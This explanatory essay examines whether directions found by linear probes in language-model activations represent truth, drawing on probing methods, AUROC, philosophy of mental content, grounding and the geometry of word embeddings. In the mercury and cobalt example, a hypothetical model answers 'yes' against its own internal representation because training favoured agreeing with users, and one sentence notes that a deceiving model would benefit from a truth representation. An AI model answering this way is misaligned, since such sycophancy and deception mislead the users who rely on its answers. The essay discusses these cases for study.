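# Whether Directions and Clusters Inside a Model Track Truth

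## Activations, directions and probes, and the claims made about them

A large language model takes in text and computes a probability for every word, or fragment of a word, that could come next. Between the text and those probabilities, it computes long lists of numbers. Researchers have searched these lists for a pattern that distinguishes true statements from false ones, and they often find a simple one. If each list gives the coordinates of a point, the points for true and false statements tend to fall on opposite sides of a plane. Researchers disagree on what this shows about the model. The question arose partly because models output falsehoods, in some cases apparently despite containing the right information. It also arose because early classifiers built to detect truth from these internal numbers failed on statements as simple as those containing the word "not", as Marks and Tegmark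 (2023) recount in *The Geometry of Truth*.

### From a sentence to a point

The models in question are transformers, the network design behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and looks up a starting vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each one. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers; GPT-3, a model of 2020, has 96. A layer does two things. Its attention part moves information from one token's vector to another's, and its multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms each token's vector separately. Both parts add their result to the vector already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step from one layer to the next as

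h′ = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′ + MLP(h′)

where h(ℓ) stands for the vectors after layer ℓ. The vector at any depth is therefore the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer the model converts it into probabilities for the next token.

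An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one token. The list has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, and it defines a point in a space with that many dimensions. The choice of token matters because attention in models of this type reaches only backwards. In "The city of Paris is in France.", the activation for "Paris" cannot contain information from the later word "France", while the activation for the full stop can contain information about the whole sentence. Before the first layer, the full stop has the same vector in every sentence (position aside), so any later difference must come from the layers. Marks and Tegmark therefore use the closing punctuation mark. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, try both the last token and the average over all tokens, at every layer.

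A direction is a fixed vector θ in the same space. To project an activation x onto it, one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products to get a single score, θᵀx. (A strict projection also divides by the length of θ, which rescales all scores equally and keeps their order.) All points with the same score lie on a plane perpendicular to θ, so a direction and a cut-off divide the space in two. Researchers look at directions rather than single entries because the individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special status. As Elhage and colleagues explain, one could rotate the whole residual stream, together with the matrices that act on it, without changing the model's behavior.

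A cluster is a group of activations that are closer to one another than to the rest. Clusters and directions are easy to confuse because a direction can always separate two tight, distant clusters. But a direction can also separate points that don't form clusters, as the example below shows.

### Fitting a linear probe

A linear probe is a classifier that scores activations along one direction. It is fitted to labelled examples while the model stays unchanged. The name "probe" comes from Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) treats their work as the early influential case.

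The difference of means takes the average activation of the true statements, μ⁺, and the average activation of the false ones, μ⁻, and subtracts:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

A probe needs a cut-off to turn scores into verdicts, and a natural choice is halfway between the scores of the two means. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) uses a probe of this form.

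Logistic regression instead searches for a direction w and an offset b that make the labels as probable as possible. It assigns each activation a probability of being true,

p(x) = σ(wᵀx + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

and adjusts w and b to minimise the total of

−[y log p(x) + (1 − y) log(1 − p(x))]

over the examples, where y is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. A confident wrong verdict adds a great deal to this total and a confident right one almost nothing, so the examples near the border largely decide where the plane goes.

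The table gives invented activations for six statements in a toy model, where each activation has only two entries.

| Statement | Label | Activation | Score along (2, 1) | Score along (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | (5, 5) | 15 | 5 |
| Lima is in Peru | true | (3, 3) | 9 | 3 |
| Accra is in Ghana | true | (1, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| Paris is in Peru | false | (2, 4) | 8 | 0 |
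| Lima is in Ghana | false | (1, 2) | 4 | 0 |
| Accra is in France | false | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The true statements average (3, 3) and the false ones (1, 2), so the difference of means is (2, 1). "Paris is in France" then scores 2 × 5 + 1 × 5 = 15, and the other statements are scored the same way. The two means score 9 and 4, so the cut-off is halfway between them, at 6.5. Four statements fall on the correct side of it, but "Accra is in Ghana" scores too low and "Paris is in Peru" scores too high.

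AUROC, the usual measure of such a probe, needs no cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true item scores above a randomly chosen false one, so 1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance level, and 0 is a completely reversed ranking. Three true and three false statements make nine true-false pairs. Paris–France and Lima–Peru each score above all three false statements, and Accra–Ghana scores above only one. The true statement therefore scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, which gives an AUROC of 7/9, or about 0.78.

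Both entries are larger for the better-known cities, so a direction that adds them together reflects fame as well as truth. Logistic regression avoids this problem. Marks and Tegmark note that when a plane can separate the examples perfectly, logistic regression converges on the plane with the widest margin. For these six points, that plane has the direction (2, −1). Subtracting one entry from the other cancels most of the effect of fame, and the AUROC rises to 1. Marks and Tegmark also give a corrected difference of means, θᵀΣ⁻¹x, in which Σ describes how the activations spread around their own class mean. In the toy case, this gives the direction (10, −7), which is close to the one from logistic regression and also ranks every pair correctly.

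The direction (2, −1) may not be the one along which the toy model encodes truth. Marks and Tegmark point out that if a model encodes truth along one direction and something else along another that is not at right angles to it, logistic regression tilts away from the truth direction to cancel the interference. A direction that classifies statements better may therefore be a worse guide to how the model encodes truth. The six points also don't form separate true and false clusters, since the nearest neighbour of the true statement "Accra is in Ghana" is the false statement "Lima is in Ghana".

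A failed probe is also weak evidence that the information is absent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* stresses that the information may be present in a form that no single direction recovers.

### Held-out and off-distribution data

An AUROC of 1 on the examples used to find the direction means little. In a space of d dimensions, some hyperplane will separate d + 1 points in general position even if their labels are random. Activations in Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model, have 4,096 entries, and datasets of true and false statements are often smaller than that.

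Researchers therefore set some examples aside. Marks and Tegmark fit their probes on a random 80 per cent of a dataset and, when they test on that same dataset, use the remaining 20 per cent. This guards against probes that memorise accidental features of the fitting data, provided that the test examples aren't too closely related to the fitting examples. If "Paris is in France" is in the fitting data and "Paris is in Peru" is in the test data, the probe has already been fitted on a statement about Paris. Goel and colleagues address this problem in their arithmetic data by keeping all versions of a problem on one side of the split.

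Held-out data still share their topic, template and source with the fitting data. Off-distribution data differ from the data used to fit the model or the probe, for example in subject, language, prompt format or the use of negation. Suppose "not" is added to each of the six toy statements, which flips every label, and the toy model places each negated statement exactly where it placed the original. The scores stay the same, so the AUROC drops from 1 to 0 along (2, −1) and from 7/9 to 2/9 along (2, 1), which no held-out test on the original template could have revealed.

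Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, use a formula that makes the dependence on the test data explicit. If the scores in each class follow a bell curve, then

AUROC = Φ(SNR / √2), with SNR = wᵀδ / √(wᵀΣw)

where δ is the difference between the class means, Σ is the average spread within the classes, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probe supplies only w. Both δ and Σ belong to the data under test, so a fixed direction has no AUROC of its own, only one for each dataset. Where the new classes differ along w in the opposite sense, SNR is negative and the AUROC falls below 0.5.

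### Five claims

Someone who writes that a model "has a linear representation of truth" may be asserting any of five things.

- Separability: some direction separates true from false statements in a given dataset.
- Tracking: the score along that direction goes on following truth in new conditions.
- Representation: the direction stands for truth, so that truth, and not some companion of truth, is its content.
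- Use: the model's later computation, and so its output, depends on that representation.
- Structural match: the arrangement of the model's concepts mirrors the relations among the things in the world that they concern.

A high AUROC on held-out data establishes separability. This makes the property decodable, meaning that a probe can recover it from the activations. Barez and colleagues count probing as evidence only of decodability unless an intervention on the model backs it up. Tracking also requires the separation to hold under new conditions, and a researcher can test only a sample of those.

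To say that a score represents truth is to make a claim about what the score stands for, beyond how well it predicts. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, distinguish the vehicle of a representation, here a direction in activation space, from its content, the condition in the world that the vehicle stands for. Theories of content try to explain why a vehicle has one content rather than another. Even without choosing a theory, we can see that a score could track truth without representing it, or represent truth but track it poorly. For example, a score might follow whether encyclopaedias state a claim, and match truth in every case anyone checks. A fuel gauge with a sticking needle, on the other hand, still represents the level in the tank but shows the wrong level. Similarly, a model that represents truth could classify some false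 statements as true because its information is wrong, which would lower its AUROC.

A probe may decode information that the model doesn't use, just as a forester can read a tree's age from its rings even though the tree doesn't use that information. Under the definition Williams and colleagues adopt, a representation has the function of carrying information and thereby driving behaviour, so a pattern that can be decoded but isn't used would not qualify. Use doesn't show that a direction represents truth, however, because a model's output may depend heavily on a direction that represents plausibility. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure in activation space that predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. On a dataset where the plausible statements are also the true ones, a plausibility direction could appear to meet both conditions for a truth feature.

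The calendar is the standard example of structural match. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an essay by Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models, describes the months as lying on a loop in activation space, with January near December and far from July. The loop reflects how the months are placed relative to one another, and it would exist even if no direction separated "March comes before April" from "April comes before March". A model could also have an excellent truth score and still arrange the months wrongly. Goodfire argues that many concepts lie along curves, which a straight line describes poorly, so directions in general should be treated with some caution.

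### Truth, belief, correct answers and validity

The word "truth" needs similar care, because four properties compete for it.

Whether a statement is true depends on the world. Marks and Tegmark study only this property, in plain factual statements, and set aside deception, compliance with instructions and the correctness of answers. Whether models have beliefs is controversial, and "belief" here means only an internal state that takes a statement to be true. Some definitions of truth in the probing literature are really definitions of belief. For example, *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) counts a statement as true when the model's internal knowledge gives it a high enough probability. Answer correctness is a property of the model's output in reply to a question. It can differ from belief, since a model may encode the right answer while generating a wrong one, according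 to the review of earlier work in *Not One Belief* (2026). Logical validity is a property of arguments. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, even if the premises are in fact false.

Suppose a user gives a model two arguments and asks whether each conclusion is true. The first argument is that all metals are solid at room temperature and mercury is a metal, so mercury is solid at room temperature. The second is that some metals are magnetic and cobalt is a metal, so cobalt is magnetic. The model represents both conclusions as false, although cobalt is in fact magnetic. It answers "no" about mercury, but it answers "yes" about cobalt because its training favoured agreement with the user.

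| | Mercury | Cobalt |
|---|---|---|
| Is the conclusion true? | no | yes |
| Does the model believe it? | no | no |
| Is the model's answer correct? | yes | yes |
| Is the argument valid? | yes | no |

No two rows match, so a researcher who labelled these items by truth, belief, correctness or validity would fit a different probe in each case. In most datasets the difference is hard to see. Marks and Tegmark chose statements whose truth their models were very likely to know. This keeps the models' ignorance from affecting the results, but it also makes the truth and belief rows nearly identical, so a probe that separates the statements perfectly could be detecting either truth or belief.

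## What it would take for a direction to represent truth

Suppose a direction in some model gives high scores to true statements and low scores to false ones, except that it also gives a high score to "Goldfish have a memory of three seconds", a falsehood that people have repeated for decades. These scores fit two interpretations. The direction may represent truth, in which case the goldfish score is an error, or it may represent something like "people commonly assert this", in which case the score is correct.

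A closer look at the correlation doesn't help, and may even favour the wrong answer. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, measures the information that one variable X carries about another, Y, as

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

where H(X) is the average surprise at learning the value of X, and H(X|Y) is the surprise that remains for someone who already has the value of Y. Take 100 statements, of which 50 are true and commonly asserted, 40 are false and hardly ever asserted, and 10 are popular myths. If the score is high for the true statements and the myths, it carries 0.97 bits about whether people assert a statement and only 0.61 bits about whether the statement is true. Without the ten myths, the two figures are equal.

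There are two other reasons why carrying information about truth isn't enough to represent it. First, information is symmetric. A statement's truth carries exactly as much information about the score as the score carries about its truth, but nobody thinks that the truth of a statement represents a number inside a computer. Second, a thing can carry information about something it doesn't represent. Yetman points out that his map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but the map represents the streets, not the ink.

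### The disjunction problem

The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a more general form of the goldfish difficulty famous as the disjunction problem. If a thought represents whatever reliably causes it, and both horses and cows on dark nights reliably cause the thought "horse", then that thought represents "horse or cow on a dark night". Someone who takes a cow for a horse in the dark has therefore made no mistake. Any apparent error can be removed by widening what the thought is said to represent, so the theory leaves no difference between representing something wrongly and representing something else.

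In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) groups theories of what determines a state's content according to the facts they rely on. Informational theories rely mostly on what a state correlates with in its current environment, teleological theories on what it correlated with while evolution or learning was shaping it, and causal theories on what normally causes it.

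Fred Dretske gave the best-known informational answer, which adds a learning period. While a child is learning "horse", a teacher corrects the child's mistakes, so the thought comes to carry information about horses alone. That fixes its content, so later uses can be wrong. Fodor objected that a cow on a dark night would also have caused the thought during the learning period. In his view, the thought was correlated with horses or cows all along, and the teacher just happened not to present a cow in the dark. The answer has a further weakness for language models, because their training text contains falsehoods such as the goldfish myth from the start.

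Teleological theories, or teleosemantics, appeal to function. A heart can fail to pump blood because pumping blood is its function, and a state can misrepresent in the same sense if evolution or learning gave it the function of indicating something. The standard objection is that this history can leave the state's content open. Frogs snap at small dark moving things, which were mostly flies in the ponds where frogs evolved, and flies were food. Selection would have favoured the frog's detector equally whether we describe its function as indicating flies, food or small dark moving things. Ruth Millikan, one of the founders of the approach, bases the content on what the part of the system that uses the state requires to perform its own function. The frog's stomach requires food. But in a language model in its first stage of training, the later layers use the state to help predict the next word,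 and for that purpose "people assert this" may be more useful than "this is true".

Fodor's own answer was that a thought's content is the cause on which its other causes depend. Cows cause "horse" thoughts only because horses do. If horses stopped causing them, cows would stop too, but horses would still cause them if cows stopped. Critics reply that horses and cows in the dark both cause the thought by looking like a horse, so the dependence seems to lead back to the look and not to the horse. The same reply has some force against a truth direction. True statements and myths may both get high scores because many texts assert them, in which case both scores depend on assertion.

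None of these answers establishes that a given direction represents truth, but they do show that the relevant evidence includes what training rewarded the state for and what the score would be if truth no longer correlated with the properties that usually accompany it.

### Information, use and the possibility of error

In 2023 the philosopher Jacqueline Harding turned these ideas into conditions for probes. She was concerned with linguistic properties of a model's input, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, summarise her three conditions:

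- Information: the pattern of activations that the probe identifies bears information about the property.
- Use: the model actually uses the pattern, in the right way, to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations could, in principle, misrepresent the property.

Grammatical number illustrates the conditions. After the word "People", a model should give "are" a higher probability than "is". If someone edits the activation so that it encodes a singular noun, "is" should become more likely than "are". The edited activation then misrepresents the noun as singular, and the model makes the kind of mistake one would expect.

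Chalmers agrees that information (what causes a state) and use (what the state then causes) both help determine content, and observes that theories increasingly appeal to both. He argues that information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. Use works better for those concepts but often leaves several contents possible. Truth is much closer to an abstract concept than to something perceived, so a probe that relies on information alone is weak evidence that a direction represents truth. Chalmers treats Harding's third condition as a test of theories rather than as something that determines content. By this test, a theory of what a state represents is bad if it implies that the state could never be wrong.

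Herrmann and Levinstein drop the third condition for a different reason. They argue that it is redundant, because a model that represents truth can misrepresent a claim by giving it the wrong truth value. This is correct, but it assumes that we already know what the direction represents. If the direction represents whether a claim is commonly asserted, its high score for the goldfish myth is not a misrepresentation. Chalmers's reading of the condition is more helpful, because it explains why we can't find errors just by comparing scores with the facts.

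Yetman offers four conditions that he considers jointly sufficient for a state to represent a feature: (1) the state carries information about the feature; (2) the system can exploit that information; (3) doing so enables robust behaviour towards the feature, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances; and (4) the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. By the last condition, the map doesn't represent the ink, because Yetman uses the map to find his way through the streets but does nothing in relation to the ink.

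Sceptics about probes object that a classifier may have found something that only correlates with the property its designers had in mind. Yetman defends the experimental techniques researchers use to look for representations. He thinks they can find out whether a state is exploitable by altering it and seeing whether the behaviour changes in ways that fit the state's supposed content. On this approach, the sceptics' worry is an ordinary measurement problem, like a thermometer reading too high in direct sunlight, which we check for by moving it into the shade. With a probe, we can name the suspected correlate, find cases where it differs from truth, and see which of the two the probe's score and the model's behaviour follow, although this only tests correlates that someone has thought of.

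### Four standards and a hard case

Herrmann and Levinstein ask when it is useful to treat an internal state of a language model as something like a belief, which is a narrower question than Fodor's. Their four standards (accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use) all come in degrees. They worry about properties that often accompany truth, such as "true and easily verifiable online" and "believed by most Westerners". A direction whose score represents "most people would say so", a slightly simpler version of the second property, is a good test case for all four standards.

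**Accuracy** requires that the verdicts decoded from the representation be reasonably accurate on datasets where we expect the model to have true beliefs. If the model has plain beliefs, many of them should be true. If it has degrees of belief, they should do well under a strictly proper scoring rule, which is a rule that rewards honest reports. For example, the Brier rule pays 1 − (1 − x)² if a claim is true and 1 − x² if it is false, where x is the reported probability. Someone whose real degree of belief is p expects to receive

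p[1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − p)[1 − x²].

The slope of this expression with respect to x is 2(p − x), so the expected payment is highest when x = p.

Herrmann and Levinstein considered asking for reasonable beliefs instead of accurate ones, since a model that learned from misleading text could have beliefs that are reasonable but false. They chose accuracy because it is much easier to test and because true beliefs explain why models succeed at tasks. But testing accuracy requires settled, unambiguous claims, which excludes ones like "Humans have free will." Most of the claims that qualify are also what most people would say, so a direction that tracks what most people would say passes the test too.

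Settled claims that most people get wrong make the test harder. In the Monty Hall game, a prize is behind one of three doors. After the player picks a door, the host, who knows where the prize is, opens one of the other two to show that it is empty. The player may then switch to the remaining door. Switching wins two times in three, though most people think it makes no difference. On a dataset of such cases, a direction that tracks what most people believe would fail, but one that tracks what textbooks would say would still pass.

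**Coherence** requires the representation to be consistent and rich. Consistency means that plain beliefs obey logic, degrees of belief obey the axioms of probability, and sentences with the same meaning get the same verdict. Richness means that the representation works for logical combinations of sentences as well as for simple ones. This standard doesn't need an answer key. Nobody can say whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but coherent degrees of belief that it is even and that it is odd must add up to 1. The early probes that failed on the word "not" fell short of this standard, as Levinstein and Herrmann had found in previous work.

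Herrmann and Levinstein list "believed by most Westerners" among the many structures that satisfy coherence. Whether they are right depends on how the direction counts opinions, even among three people who are each perfectly consistent.

| | Keynesian economics is broadly correct | Humans have free will | Both | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no | yes |
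| Carla | no | yes | no | yes |
| Majority verdict | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Share saying yes | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

The majority accepts each claim but rejects their conjunction, so a direction that gives the majority verdict is inconsistent. The shares of people who agree still obey the axioms of probability. Two-thirds accept each claim, one-third accept both, and everyone accepts at least one: 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. A direction whose score is the share of people who would agree therefore passes the consistency test if each person is consistent. This test can detect a direction that gives the majority verdict on contested questions, but it can't distinguish a degree of belief from the share of people who agree.

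**Uniformity** requires a consistent representation that can be decoded the same way across all subjects. A model that stored truth along the same line for geography and arithmetic, but with the sign reversed, would fail because it would need two ways of decoding. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that this standard is partly for our benefit. If a model tracked truth in a piecemeal way that we couldn't read, they would say that it tracks truth in a sense but has no single belief-like representation. What counts as uniform may also change as methods improve. The "most people" direction does well on everyday subjects but badly on subjects like organic chemistry, where most people have no opinion, so uniformity is most informative when the subjects include some of that kind.

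**Use** requires that the model tend to use the representation, in a role appropriate for belief, to determine what it outputs. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, someone going out in the rain can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and the model recommends the umbrella. If pushing its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity makes it recommend the newspaper instead, that is evidence of use. But most people would also say that umbrellas keep people dry, so a "most people" direction could produce the same change. The Monty Hall game is again a better test. A model should draw on popular opinion when predicting how the public will answer a survey, but on what is true when advising a player who wants to win. A truth direction ought to affect that advice even when the true answer differs from the popular one.

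A system can use a representation without getting good results. Yetman imagines someone who lines up the compass rose on a map of Toronto the wrong way round and reliably gets lost, but is still using a map of Toronto. Similarly, a model that set out to deceive would find a representation of truth useful, since, as Herrmann and Levinstein note, true beliefs would make it better at deceiving.

### Can text alone give a model states about the world?

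So far we have assumed that the states of a language model can be about goldfish, umbrellas and doors. Some philosophers and linguists deny this. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the case in 2020 with a story that Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, retell. Two castaways on separate islands send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A brilliant octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the signals without ever seeing what they refer to, and then cuts the cable and answers both people itself. It may send "coconut" at all the right moments, but it has never had anything to do with a coconut. The argument can be set out in steps:

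1. A system that learns only from text encounters word forms and the patterns in which they occur.
2. Those patterns connect word forms to other word forms and not to things.
3. A state is about a thing only if something connects it to that thing independently of anyone's interpretation.
4. Therefore the states of such a system are not about anything outside text, and its outputs have meaning only for the people who read them.

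If this is right, there is reason to doubt that a direction could represent truth, even before anyone measures one. Whether "Paris is in France" is true depends on Paris. A model with no states about Paris could have a score for how well the sentence fits with other sentences, but it is hard to see how that score could represent the sentence's truth.

Stevan Harnad posed an earlier form of this problem for older AI systems in 1990. He asked whether anyone could learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, in which every definition leads only to more Chinese. The usual word for what is missing is "grounding", which, according to Coelho Mollo and Millière, covers at least five kinds of connection. A representation may be connected to the thing it refers to, to sensory and motor representations, to other words, to a partner's understanding in conversation, or to entries in a database. They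 argue that only the first, referential grounding, solves the problem, because the others connect representations to more representations.

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept the third step and reject the second. What people write depends on what they see and do, so text carries information about the world indirectly. They observe that indirectness does not stop us from learning about quarks and ancient cities through books, diagrams and instruments. They concede that a language model differs substantially from us because it depends entirely on such intermediaries.

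Information isn't enough, as Fodor's problem showed, so they add the teleological condition that training must have favoured the state because it carried that information. Their main argument is that developers further train modern chatbots to meet standards such as factual accuracy. Whether an answer meets such a standard depends on how the world is, so this training preserves states because they carry information about the world. More tentatively, they suggest that training on prediction alone can sometimes do the same. A model trained only to predict legal moves in a board game may develop states that track the position on the board, because tracking the position helps it predict the next move.

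Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a camera or a robot body would not settle the matter more simply. They imagine implants that record everything that millions of people see, hear and do over their lifetimes, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network would have plenty of sights and sounds, but its only contact with the world would still be through recordings of other people's contact with it. They conclude that senses and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding.

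Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, objects that the whole approach is misconceived because grounding, if it is real, is not a linguistic relation, and every theory of it only adds another description in language. That seems true but not very damaging, since a theory of grounding only has to describe the relation, just as a theory of digestion describes digestion without digesting anything.

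The argument from further training has a more serious weakness when applied to truth. In the usual method, as Herrmann and Levinstein describe it, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more likely. A false answer that the raters believe does as well as a true one, so training may select for "a rater would accept this", which brings back the disjunction problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument may well show that a model has states about Paris, but it gives much less support to the claim that the score along some direction stands for truth rather than acceptance. Training that checks answers against something other than opinion, for instance by running code to see whether it works, would support that claim better.

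Their account also implies that geometry alone can't determine content. Chalmers recalls Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that its lakes and rivers contain XYZ, a different liquid that looks and tastes like water. Before modern chemistry, people on the two planets could have written the same texts. Two models that learned from those texts would have the same activations and directions, but if content depends on the environment, one would have states about H₂O and the other about XYZ. Chalmers suggests that interpreters can either take the environment into account or settle for "narrow" content, which depends only on what is inside the system. They might read the state as "the clear liquid around here", for example, which would be enough for most practical purposes.

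### Truth as part of linguistic practice

Inferentialists would also question the third step of the argument as it stands. They hold that the meaning of a word lies mainly in its role in inference. To understand "and" is to know that "A and B" follows from A together with B, and that A and B each follow from "A and B". To understand "larger" is partly to know that if one town is larger than another, the second is not larger than the first. Robert Brandom, the best-known defender of the view, treats "true" in a similar way. On his account, someone who says "That's true" of a remark is endorsing it and taking on the same commitments as the person who made it, rather than describing a property of the remark.

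On this view, a direction represents truth if its score plays the right part in the model's inferences. The model should accept a sentence if and only if it accepts the statement that the sentence is true. If it accepts two claims, it should also accept their conjunction, and if it accepts a claim, it should reject anything incompatible with it. Text is full of such patterns, so a system that learns from text could in principle acquire them all. The view also works well for words like "addition" and "democracy", where Chalmers finds information least helpful.

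An account based on inferential role also helps with the goldfish example. People can say "Most people believe it, but it's false" without contradicting themselves, whereas "It's true, but it's false" is a contradiction. So a score that follows popular opinion doesn't have the inferential role of truth. We can test for this without a list of true statements, because a score has the wrong role if its value for a claim always rises and falls with its value for "most people would say that" followed by the claim.

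Coelho Mollo and Millière object that indefinitely many networks of representations are coherent, so something other than coherence must pick out the ones that fit our world. For example, an atlas could swap "Peru" and "Ghana" throughout, along with every other name and fact that would reveal the swap. Every inference would still work, but the atlas would place Lima in Ghana. An inferentialist of Brandom's kind can reply that linguistic practice includes more than moves from sentence to sentence. People also say "That's red" when they see something red, and act on what they conclude. But this reply relies on the connections to the world that a system trained only on text seems to lack, so an inferentialist who uses it must explain how the model shares in them. The most natural explanation is that the model inherits them from the people who wrote the text, which is close to what Coelho Mollo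 and Millière say.

### Being about the world and being right about it

Much of the public argument about language models confuses whether their states are about the world with whether those states are correct. A fuel gauge with a sticking needle can be wrong about the tank only because its reading is about the tank. Pebbles that happen to spell "Toronto 50 km" aren't about any city, so they can't be wrong about one.

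A model's false statements are therefore no evidence that its states lack content. Chalmers similarly points out that people get many things wrong, yet nobody concludes that they have no beliefs. He suggests that a model's consistently giving the same wrong answer points to a false belief, whereas an answer that changes with the wording of the prompt suggests that the model has no stable belief. By that test, there is better evidence of a belief about goldfish in a model that repeats the goldfish myth however the question is worded than in one that answers correctly half the time.

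Accuracy doesn't prove content either. The octopus could tell the castaways many true things about coconuts, but it wouldn't mean any of them if Bender and Koller are right.

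## How learning to predict text produces semantic geometry

A language model develops structures such as a direction for season or a cluster of mammals as a by-product of being trained to predict text. The process is easiest to follow in word embeddings, an older and simpler kind of model that gives each word the same vector in every sentence. The best known, word2vec (2013), learns only from which words occur near each other.

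### From counts to coordinates

Let P_ij be the frequency with which words i and j occur within a few words of each other, and let P_i and P_j be their separate frequencies. If the words had nothing to do with each other, P_ij would equal P_i × P_j. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, record the departures from chance in a matrix with the entries

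M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

An entry is positive if the two words occur together more often than they would by chance, and negative if they occur together less often. All entries are between −2 and 2.

Word2vec moves the vectors of words that occur together towards each other and pushes the vectors of unrelated words apart. Two of the same researchers had shown earlier that this is roughly equivalent to factorising the matrix, which means finding vectors w whose products approximate its entries, so that w_i · w_j ≈ M_ij. The solution uses the matrix's eigenvectors, which are patterns that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, and its eigenvalues, which are the amounts of stretching. A word's first coordinate is its entry in the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, multiplied by the square root of that eigenvalue. Each later coordinate comes from the next eigenvector in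 the same way.

Here is an invented matrix for four words. The entry 0.75 means that "frost" and "shiver" occur together 2.2 times as often as they would by chance.

| | frost | shiver | beach | sunbathe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| frost | 1.25 | 0.75 | −0.75 | −1.25 |
| shiver | 0.75 | 1.25 | −1.25 | −0.75 |
| beach | −0.75 | −1.25 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| sunbathe | −1.25 | −0.75 | 0.75 | 1.25 |

One eigenvector is (½, ½, −½, −½), with eigenvalue 4, and another is (½, −½, ½, −½), with eigenvalue 1. The resulting vectors are (1, 0.5) for "frost", (1, −0.5) for "shiver", (−1, 0.5) for "beach" and (−1, −0.5) for "sunbathe". Their dot products reproduce the table. For example, the dot product of "frost" and "shiver" is 1 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The first coordinate is a direction for season, and the second is a direction that separates nouns from verbs. The words also form a winter cluster and a summer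 cluster, because words from the same season are 1 apart and words from different seasons are at least 2 apart. If the vectors had only one coordinate, it would represent season rather than grammar, because season has the larger eigenvalue.

A language model learns to predict the next word from its context, meaning all the text before it. *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) represents the training data as a matrix with a row for each word and a column for each context. An entry is 1 if the word ever follows that context in the data and 0 if it never does, and each column's average is then subtracted. If the model is flexible enough to give each context any vector, training leads to word vectors and context vectors that approximately factorise this matrix. In a small dataset of sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is…", the strongest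 pattern in the matrix separated plants from animals, and the next separated mammals from other animals. Clusters correspond to combinations of positive and negative signs on several patterns, and each added pattern narrows the group, for example from animals to mammals to felines.

This account explains similarity only between contexts that share possible next words, and most long contexts occur just once. Existing theory predicts that contexts with different next words should then end up equally far apart, whatever they mean. *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) tested this with small transformers and artificial languages. In one of these, the model had to answer "red circle" to inputs such as "dark red, small circle", with no indication that "red circle" and "red square" had anything in common. Early in training, inputs that shared a colour or a shape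 still had similar activations, probably because they shared words. By the end of a very long training run, the largest model had lost most of this structure in its last layer, although some could remain in earlier layers. Shared next words are therefore not the only source of semantic geometry, and how much of it a researcher finds may depend on the layer and the length of training.

### Months, years and maps

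The loop of months in activation space has the same kind of explanation, which is easier to see with the four seasons. Suppose a matrix records how often each pair of seasons occurs together in text, and its entries depend only on how far apart the seasons are in the year, with 1 for a season and itself, 0 for neighbouring seasons and −1 for opposite ones. The winter row is then (1, 0, −1, 0), and each later row shifts this pattern one place to the right. Factorising the matrix gives winter the coordinates (1, 0), spring (0, 1), summer (−1, 0) and autumn (0, −1), which are four evenly spaced points on a circle.

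Karkada and colleagues prove a general version. They call the condition translation symmetry, since it means that moving both words along the calendar by the same amount changes nothing. Under this condition the eigenvectors are waves, and they come in pairs with equal eigenvalues. The slowest pair gives month number m the coordinates

a cos(2πm/12) and a sin(2πm/12)

which describe a circle of radius a. Faster waves add smaller ripples in further dimensions. Historical years produce an open curve instead, because the last year doesn't lead back to the first. Word embeddings trained on Wikipedia had the predicted shapes, as did activations in Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google. The theory covers only word embeddings, so its fit to Gemma is an empirical finding.

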